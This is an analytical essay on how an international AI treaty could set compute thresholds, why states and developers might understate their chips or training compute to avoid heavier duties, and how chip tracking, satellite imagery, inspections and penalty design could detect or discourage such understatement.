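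The proposed thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a new run of that size, while the other four proposals would not restrict it. The same draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

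These proposals all apply duties to a training run, a model or a group of chips, whichever country it is in, rather than sorting states into classes. In practice a state would still graduate to heavier duties, because a government with no covered projects would have little to do until one of its developers crossed the threshold.

Stauffacher's proposal comes closest to the bargain behind the LDC list. It pairs duties at the frontier with help for other countries, such as shared regional computing centres and support for adapting open models. Stauffacher does not propose ending that help once a country's own developers cross the threshold, but if it did end then, the government would have reason to understate their capability to keep the help as well as to avoid the duties.

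His model is the set of rules that governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Regulators score banks on size and other measures, and those with high scores must hold more capital. Markus Behn and colleagues found that banks reduced some of their activities at the end of the year, when regulators took the measurements, which could lower a bank's capital requirement or keep it off the list of banks subject to the rules. The figures were accurate on the day but understated the banks' activity during the rest of the year. In 2024 the international committee that sets the rules proposed using averages over the whole year instead.

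### Three possible indicators

A treaty could classify states by the number of AI chips on their territory, the size of their largest training run, or their best model's test results.

| Indicator | Who holds the information | Main ambiguity | Reliability compared with income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips on a state's territory | Chip makers, cloud companies, data centre owners | Chips that foreigners rent | Better for totals, because sellers keep records; worse for who uses the chips |
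| Largest training run | The developer, sometimes a cloud company | Which operations count | Worse, because outsiders have few records to compare |
| Tested ability of the best model | The developer and any testers it admits | Unreleased models and the choice of tests | Worst, because the measure itself is unsettled |

Chips are the easiest of the three to count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. A treaty body could check a state's declaration against these companies' sales records, much as the ozone treaty's auditors could check import figures against exporters' records. National income can't be checked this way because there is no seller with matching records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips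 to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

But a chip, its owner and its user may be in three different countries. Suppose a treaty puts heavier duties on states with more than 120,000 chips. A country has 100,000 on its territory and rents 20,000 of them to foreigners, while its own companies rent 60,000 abroad. It has 100,000 chips if the treaty counts them by location, which keeps it in the lighter tier, but 140,000 if the treaty counts them by user, which moves it to the heavier tier. Its government could argue for counting by location, as Ireland argued for new regional boundaries, without hiding anything.

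American export controls already depend on more than where chips are shipped. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to May 2026 guidance from BIS (2026), the US agency that runs export controls.

The size of a training run is harder to check. For a common type of model, engineers estimate it from the number of adjustable values in the model (parameters) and the amount of text it learns from, measured in word fragments (tokens):

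training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 10% less text, it would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below a threshold of 10²⁵. The developer could either train on less text or train on all of it and report less.

A state could also leave some computation out of the total it reports. The EU's AI Act counts computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model later. California's law mentions fine-tuning and other later changes but does not name artificial data, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same model under the two laws. Statisticians have argued over such definitions for decades and have international rules for measuring income, but AI developers have no comparable rules for counting computation.

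Testing a developer's best model would come closest to measuring the capabilities a treaty is meant to address, but it also depends most on the developer's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties: testers must know they have the right model, both sides need to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure the relevant capabilities. A developer may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Even the right model can score below its ability on a test.

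Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proving a training run stayed below a compute limit does not prove that the limit reduces the danger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, came close to the best American models but took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A state could therefore build a very capable model, report its compute accurately and still stay below a treaty's threshold.

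A finance ministry has its own statistical office, but a government may not know how large its companies' training runs are or what their unreleased models can do. It could therefore understate either unintentionally.

### Feigned weakness and dangerous inspections

In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from advancing through North Korea, yet it moved more than 300,000 troops there in secret. American commanders, who thought they faced no more than about 70,000, launched an offensive, which the Chinese army shattered. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) tries to explain why a state would hide strength that might have deterred its opponent.

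In his model, a state makes a demand, and its opponent either accepts it or goes to war. The opponent doesn't know whether the state is weak or strong. If it chooses war, it can first pay to mobilise more forces, which is worth the cost only against a strong state. A state that looks strong therefore gets a better deal if the opponent accepts, but faces a better-prepared enemy if the opponent fights.

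Suppose a strong state has a 70% chance of winning if its opponent hasn't mobilised and 45% if it has. For a weak state, the chances are 30% and 25%. Mobilising therefore takes 25 points off a strong state's chances but only 5 off a weak one's. If it costs the opponent 15% of what the war is about, it pays only when the probability of facing a strong state is above

(0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = 50%

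A strong state that passes for weak keeps the opponent's suspicion below that level and has a 70% chance of winning instead of 45%. Slantchev shows that a strong state will therefore sometimes demand only what a weak one would, even though it gets a worse deal if the opponent agrees.

The model is about war, but a similar conflict could arise over AI. A government that reveals its compute might win better treaty terms but also prompt its rivals to restrict chip sales or speed up their own projects. In that case, a low declaration would be poor evidence of low capability.

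A state may also refuse inspections when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. In their model, a deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely accept the level of openness needed to deter cheating. For example, if deterrence requires inspections that would catch cheating 70% of the time, but the state can safely accept only those that would catch it 50% of the time, there can be no deal. If openness carried no military risk, the two sides could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

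Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The government worried that France would then stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany. A state with fewer working chips than its rivals believe could also object to AI inspectors because they would expose its weakness, and from outside it would look just like a state hiding a large project.

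In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily its operators use them. The answers could reveal how fast the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The same chips may run a chatbot in the morning and an intelligence agency's programs in the afternoon, so it is hard to inspect one use without seeing the other.

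Daley adds that better analysis may not help, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless data. An inspected state would have to consider what a rival might learn from stored records years later, so it might release less. The other side would then be less certain and demand more.

This motive to hide would exist even under a treaty that gave every state the same duties. But if only the more capable states had to admit inspectors, a government that feared inspections would have a strong reason to stay in the lighter tier, even if it didn't mind the limits on training.

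### Investment, prestige and a seat at the table

Governments also have reasons to look strong in AI, since this can help them attract data centres, engineers and foreign capital. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France. Announcements like this may even make a country look stronger than it is, since they include money that investors have promised but not yet spent.

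A treaty could also give states a reason to show their capability. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and other states with significant power or influence over AI development might join later. A middle-sized country that wanted a say in the rules would have to show that it had such power or influence. A seat on the council could be worth more to it than the prestige that Ghana and Nigeria gained from their new national accounts.

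Deterrence gives states reasons both to reveal and to conceal their AI capability. For example, a government may want rivals to know that it has strong AI for cyber defence, but not how the system works or where it runs. It can demonstrate what a model achieves without disclosing the chips behind it.

China's behaviour fits this pattern. Stauffacher notes that Chinese companies publish several of their leading models for anyone to download and adapt. This wins users and shows what Chinese engineers can do. China's most powerful supercomputers have had much less publicity.

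### China's missing supercomputers

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners take part voluntarily by running a standard calculation and submitting the result. China had more than 220 of the 500 machines in late 2019 and about 50 by 2025.

China's best supercomputers never appeared on the Top500 list. In 2021 Chinese researchers won a leading prize for a calculation that ran at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second on a new Sunway supercomputer. The American machine Frontier became the first on the list to reach that speed in 2022. The two results are not directly comparable, because the list requires more precise arithmetic. Still, experts widely believe that China had at least one machine of Frontier's class before the United States did and chose not to submit it.

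American sanctions are the usual explanation, and the timing supports it. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013. In 2015 the United States stopped exports of Intel chips for it, saying its operators were involved in nuclear weapons work. It restricted more Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers in 2019 and 2021. A centre that submitted a new machine would have shown American officials how far it had got, and perhaps drawn their attention to the maker of its chips.

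The motive is still an inference, because China's government has not publicly explained the absence. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the researchers described the Sunway machine in a scientific paper. Many AI companies elsewhere don't submit their machines either. Colossus, the huge computer that xAI built in Memphis, is not on the list, although nobody suspects the company of hiding from sanctions. xAI probably prefers to use its chips for other work instead of running a benchmark.

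If sanctions are the reason, this is the closest known case to a state hiding AI-related capability to avoid heavier treatment. It resembles the ratchet effect more than an attempt to stay below a threshold, because any new result might have led to another restriction.

### Companies near the legal thresholds

AI developers used to publish their compute use. OpenAI gave a figure for GPT-3 in 2020, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some recent notable models.

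Legal thresholds can't explain why this secrecy began, because they came later. The United States introduced a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 (and dropped it in January 2025), and EU governments and legislators agreed on theirs in December 2023. The thresholds may have given companies another reason to stay silent, but nobody has shown that they did. A company can also keep a number confidential from the public without understating it to a regulator.

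Two compute thresholds now have legal force. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. California's law, in effect since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

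Most large developers seem to have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without trying to avoid it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in July 2024, the same month that the EU published the final law. A year later, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary compliance code, which it considered too broad, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed. After disclosing the figure that brought it under the rules, Meta objected to them openly, as India did over its export subsidies.

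Some companies volunteer that a model is small. In February 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The American reporting rule had ended a month earlier and California's law did not yet exist, so this can't have been an attempt to escape either. But outsiders could not check the statement, and a regulator couldn't either without access to the company's records.

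A density test would not help much here, because outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, while a developer might only need to trim 10% to avoid the threshold. There is no good public evidence that a company has falsified its training compute, but the public data are too poor to rule it out.

Companies' behavior is also an imperfect guide to how states would behave. A large developer gains customers by releasing a powerful model, and the duties in both laws are light compared with permanent inspectors or a ban on further training. Developers might behave quite differently under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

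### Chips abroad that serve Chinese companies

Export controls create a stronger reason to hide compute than either of these laws, because a company that loses access to chips may be unable to train its next model. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. This possible route opened after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce an earlier rule on worldwide chip exports.

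Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

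BIS (2026) gives the official purpose as ensuring that nobody can get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". This shows that American officials consider the practice a real problem, but not that China's government organised it or that anyone lied about it, since renting foreign chips was often legal.

The rule creates the kind of threshold that invites understatement. A data centre in Malaysia that sells a large share of its compute to a Chinese customer now has a reason to report a smaller share, or to sell through an intermediary whose ownership is hard to trace. It could also actually reduce those sales. In early December 2026, the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, too short a time to see which option operators would choose.

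If a treaty counted chips by user, states would have an incentive to hide how much computing power they use. Counting chips by location would mean lighter duties for governments whose companies rent abroad, and would leave host countries such as Malaysia with duties for models that other countries control.

### Warships heavier than their declared tonnage

The naval treaties between the world wars are a precedent in which states clearly understated their capability. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each power's capital ships, which it defined as warships that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. A cruiser just below both limits was exempt from the cap.

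All five powers responded by legally and openly building cruisers of about 10,000 tons, many of them larger than their earlier ones. But Italy's navy wanted thicker armour than the limit allowed, and it kept declaring 10,000 tons for ships it knew were heavier. One of these, the *Gorizia*, displaced about 11,700 tons. After an explosion on board in 1936, it had to dock at Gibraltar, where British experts examined it and concluded that it broke the limit. Britain doesn't seem to have made an issue of it.

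Germany did the same with a battleship. It had agreed with Britain to a limit of 35,000 tons. It declared that figure for the *Bismarck*, which displaced about 41,000 tons. Both ships were roughly a sixth heavier than declared.

The naval treaties had no inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, governments agreed to them because they thought spies and newspapers would notice anyone building extra warships. The British Admiralty accepted in 1932 that it might miss small tonnage violations but was confident of detecting a large excess. It was right about the number of ships, because they took years to build in the open, but too confident about their weight. British naval intelligence accepted Germany's figure for the weight of the *Bismarck* until the war.

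The motive is better documented here than in any of the AI cases, because historians can compare the ships' real designs with the declarations. The Italian example also resembles graduation, since a heavier declared weight would have moved the cruisers into a class with stricter limits, whereas Germany simply cheated on a cap.

A rival will probably notice a large data centre, just as it would notice a battleship in a shipyard, but the size of a training run, like the ship's tonnage, is harder to judge from outside. A state could admit to having the chips and declare the run, but report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the other side would see nothing unusual.

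### Which states would be tempted

The United States could not credibly claim to lack frontier AI, since its companies sell their models worldwide, and China could hardly do so either. If a treaty put heavier duties on both from the start, neither could avoid them by understating its overall capability. Each could still hide a particular project, such as a military training run or an unreleased model.

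The value of hiding a project would depend on how close the race was, because one secret training run could change who is ahead when the lead is only a few months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the incentives to join an agreement may be sensitive to this gap.

Daley expects the leading country to be harder to persuade. If it believes that a large enough lead would become permanent, it has little reason to accept a treaty that gives its rivals early warning, while a country that is behind would welcome such a treaty. Such a leader doesn't need to understate anything, because it can refuse to sign.

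Secrecy is also easier for some governments than for others. American companies have to tell investors about large purchases, and journalists and former employees often reveal the rest. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections give away less about an open society because outsiders already know so much about it. A closed state gives away more by admitting inspectors, so it has a stronger motive to avoid them, and it also has a better chance of keeping a project secret.

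The temptation to hide computing power or AI capability would fall mainly on middle powers with one or two developers close to the treaty's threshold, much as Bangladesh or Ghana might have been tempted to understate their development near an income threshold. But these governments also want investment and a say in the rules, so many would rather publicize a new model than hide it. If the duties were heavy enough to outweigh those benefits, a government could ask for a higher threshold, or its developers could keep their training runs slightly below the existing one, as navies did with their 10,000-ton cruisers.

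## Could an AI treaty detect understatement, or make it not worth trying?

A government that wanted to stay below an AI treaty's threshold could leave a data centre out of its declaration, or declare it and understate the work done there. According to Baker and colleagues, to rule out both, inspectors have to confirm that every declared training run happened as described, that the resulting models meet the treaty's rules, that nobody used the declared chips for anything else, and that the state left out no facility it should have reported.

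A state that decides to cheat will usually choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose they would notice a false account of a training run 90% of the time but an undeclared facility only 15% of the time. The state would build the facility, and a 15% chance of getting caught would be too low to deter it, since understating stopped being worthwhile at 22.5% in the earlier example. Better checks on declared training runs would make no difference until inspectors also got better at finding hidden sites.

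### What each source of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and custody records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Who uses them and, without custody checks, where they are |
| Satellite and infrared images | That a large site exists, its rough capacity and when it starts running | Which chips are inside and what they compute |
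| Power use | That a site draws a large, steady load | Whether AI causes the load |
| Inspections | How many chips a known site holds | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Suppliers' documents | Orders for specialised equipment and planned capacity | Whether the owner followed the plan |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations of any kind | Projects that few people know about or dare to report |

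Chip makers' sales records identify a chip's buyer but not its location or user. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Smuggling creates another gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025.

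Customs records can expose some server smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

Without a state's help, outsiders can estimate its compute only roughly. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, bought from Chinese makers or rented abroad. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented foreign chips were the largest source of uncertainty, at anywhere from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models reached nearly the same total. Even so, if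 a treaty set its threshold at 3 million, outsiders couldn't tell whether China was above it.

A treaty could track new chips much more closely. Scher and Thiergart propose following each one from the factory to a registered data centre, where inspectors would check that a random sample was still there and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and the method needs no new technology. The main obstacles are getting governments to admit inspectors and finding the millions of chips sold before any register existed.

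Random samples work well against large diversions. If 5% of a site's registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 registered chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector has to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Most data centres do little or no AI work, and some handle government secrets. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so a search can't be limited to very large buildings.

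Satellite images are still useful for finding and measuring big sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site that seems to hold 10,000 chips could therefore hold 7,000 or 14,000, even if analysts know the chip type.

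On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had cited a figure of 15%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits. Analysts have less information about sites in more secretive countries, though Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

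Images can also contradict an official account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre where xAI had permits for 15.

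The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or judging what happens inside a site. Thermal images may help with judging activity inside. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show when a site starts running.

Electricity records can narrow the search. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, which a power company would notice. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and many smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

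Most suspicious sites would probably turn out to be false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres and five are undeclared AI sites. A screening method that flags all five, along with 5% of the others, would give inspectors about 55 sites to visit, about 50 of which would be false alarms.

Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, but they also need to know how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues describe one method, compute accounting, in which monitors add up the chip time that the declared work required and compare it with the total available. Even a small error can hide a violation. If 20,000 chips run for 30 days and monitors can't account for 10% of the time, the missing time is enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, but not a limit of 10²⁵. More precise monitoring depends on sensors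 and secure chips that engineers have yet to build or test thoroughly.

Inspectors can use suppliers' documents to find a site, because a data centre needs specialised cooling and electrical equipment as well as chips. An air-quality permit may list every backup generator and its capacity.

People can reveal almost any violation, from a hidden site to a false training record. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably left out many who build and maintain the data centres. Scher and colleagues would interview cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as researchers. A treaty could set up a whistleblower programme quickly, but the programme's success would depend on how many people knew the secret and whether they could safely report it. Secrets will become easier to keep as AI takes over more of the work.

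### How small a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate the size at which these methods fail. They conclude that outsiders can mostly detect a site down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. If a state is hiding it, they can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The first figure is based on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW.

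Cooling is why a site's size matters so much for detection. A site with 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on one so small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

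The range for deliberately hidden sites depends more on judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a specific company. They expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster, and it is ten times the 100,000 chips at the top of their range. They think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they don't estimate how likely a state would be to succeed.

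They also acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, that there is little research on concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic in 2024, when they suggested that searches might find only data centres with more than 50,000 chips. But they assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade the treaty, so their figure is within the range for deliberately hidden sites.

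### What 10,000 chips could do

In the earlier examples, an H100 performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. If 10,000 of them ran for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and nearly nine times as much as DeepSeek-R1 took. The assumed speed may also be too low. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, and it lists the H100's peak speed with them as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the same site would reach 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

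The next table uses the lower speed to show how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three of the limits in the treaty proposals.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

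A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to verify if states didn't hide their sites, because any site too small for satellites to spot would need at least eight years to complete such a run. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to verify, since 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. A state that managed to hide 100,000 chips could exceed even the 10²⁷ limit in less than a year.

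A hidden site of 10,000 chips would be small compared with the computing capacity of leading developers. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A state that hid 100,000 H100-equivalents could match OpenAI's 2023 capacity. It could not keep up in an open race, but it might get ahead if a treaty limited everyone else.

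### Why a chip count does not measure capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. A fixed threshold would miss this progress, as Ghana's old base year missed the growth of mobile phones.

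Chips also differ in ways that a single unit of measurement doesn't capture. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with American export rules. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. But they have a lot of fast memory, and an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a trained model.

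A large stock of chips doesn't prove that a country has a frontier model either, because companies may use chips to serve customers or recommend videos. Testing the models would be a more direct check. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that used security features built into chips to keep the details of safety tests confidential. Confidentiality could make developers more willing to allow tests, although they could still hold back their best model.

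### What happens after detection

Catching a state that cheats deters others only if that state is punished. If other governments were willing to impose a penalty of only 100, instead of the 300 in the earlier example, the break-even chance of detection would double from 22.5% to 45%. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from requests for clarification to sanctions and chip export controls, but point out that the harsher ones would also hurt the countries that impose them.

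Treaty designers can't count on a high chance of detection or a severe penalty, so the rules should also reduce what a state gains by understating. The examples for the four rules below use the same invented values as before: a benefit of 100 from staying in the lower tier, a penalty of 300 and a cost of 10 for misreporting.

### Raising duties gradually

Suppose the treaty divides its heavier duties into four steps, each worth 25 to avoid. A state just above one step would gain only 25 by understating, and the break-even chance of detection would be:

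(25 − 10) ÷ (25 + 300) ≈ 4.6%

An AI treaty could phase in its obligations, just as the International Development Association (IDA) hardens its loan terms in steps. The treaty could first require reports on large training runs, then safety tests, and only later permanent inspectors.

The rule loses much of its effect if the treaty also reduces the penalty for smaller violations. If the penalty falls to 75, the break-even chance rises to 15%. If the smaller lie also costs only 2.5 to arrange, the break-even chance returns to 22.5%. The treaty should therefore punish a false declaration heavily, even if the state gained little from it.

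A state could still gain the full 100 by hiding enough to stay below all four steps, although inspectors would be more likely to notice such a large omission. Some duties are also hard to divide, since a government either lets inspectors into a military site or keeps them out. A low first step would bring paperwork to states that a single high threshold would have exempted, and states with poor records would be more likely to end up on the wrong side of a step by mistake.

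### Placing states that file no data in the higher tier

If the treaty leaves states that file nothing in the lower tier, a state does better by filing nothing than by lying. It keeps the full benefit of 100, and there is no false figure for anyone to find. Moving states that don't file to the higher tier removes that benefit. The ozone treaty eventually set time limits for countries that had filed no data. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume a state is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate.

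This rule doesn't make a false report less attractive, because the break-even chance for lying stays at 22.5%. It could lead to more false reports, since states that would have stayed silent now have to file something. The treaty body would need to examine the figures and the methods behind them, as Eurostat does with national income.

The strongest objection is that the rule would give heavy duties to honest states with poor data, whatever their real capability. A government may not know how many AI chips private companies have installed. But counting chips should be easier than measuring a whole economy, and most countries probably have few to count. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though some of it is outside the United States.

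The treaty could exempt small holdings and give new members time and money to set up a register. Until the register was ready, chip makers' sales records could show whether a country might be near the threshold. A government that stayed silent to protect military secrets would be harder to accommodate. It might leave the treaty to avoid the inspections that came with the higher tier.

### Attaching benefits to the higher tier

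A state that understates its capability also gives up any benefits the treaty offers to more capable members. If those benefits are worth 60, the break-even chance of detection falls from 22.5% to 7.5%. If they are worth 90 or more, a state gains nothing by understating, even if it is never caught. Kazakhstan had this kind of incentive when it asked to join the group with heavier duties under the climate convention, because it could have sold spare emission units.

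An AI treaty could offer seats on its governing council or easier access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to entire countries. Admitting inspectors would then help a government buy more chips.

Generous benefits can tempt states to exaggerate instead. If exaggerating also costs 10 and nobody checks, it becomes worthwhile once the benefits of the higher tier exceed 110. In this example, the treaty would have to keep those benefits between 90 and 110 to remove the temptation either to understate or to exaggerate, and that range would differ from state to state. Inspectors would therefore have to check high declarations as well as low ones.

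A state might also build more AI just to qualify for a reward. Offering chips would make this worse, because they would increase the capability the treaty tries to control. Council seats avoid that problem, but they give the most capable states even more influence over the rules.

### Allowing appeals, with limits

In the earlier example, an open appeal with an 80% chance of success cut the break-even chance of detection to 3.75%. Combining appeals with gradual duties would remove the incentive to lie. An appeal against a duty worth 25 would be worth 0.8 × 25 − 5, or 15. A lie would be worth as much only if the state had no chance of getting caught.

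The repeated extensions on the LDC list show why appeals need limits. An AI treaty could allow one extension with a fixed end date and require the state to keep reporting in the meantime. Once the state had used up its appeal, the break-even chance would return to 22.5%, but by then its chips would be on the register and other governments would notice if any disappeared. An extension would also give honest states with poor data time to finish counting.

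The usual three-year extension for least developed countries would be too long for AI. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to one twenty-seventh of its original level in that time. Extensions under an AI treaty should therefore last months, and they should delay expensive duties rather than inspections or limits on dangerous training.

Member governments may find it hard to refuse requests for a second extension if the decision is theirs, as it was for Bangladesh and Nepal. The treaty could leave the decision to technical experts, but the countries with the most chips may not accept a body that can overrule them.
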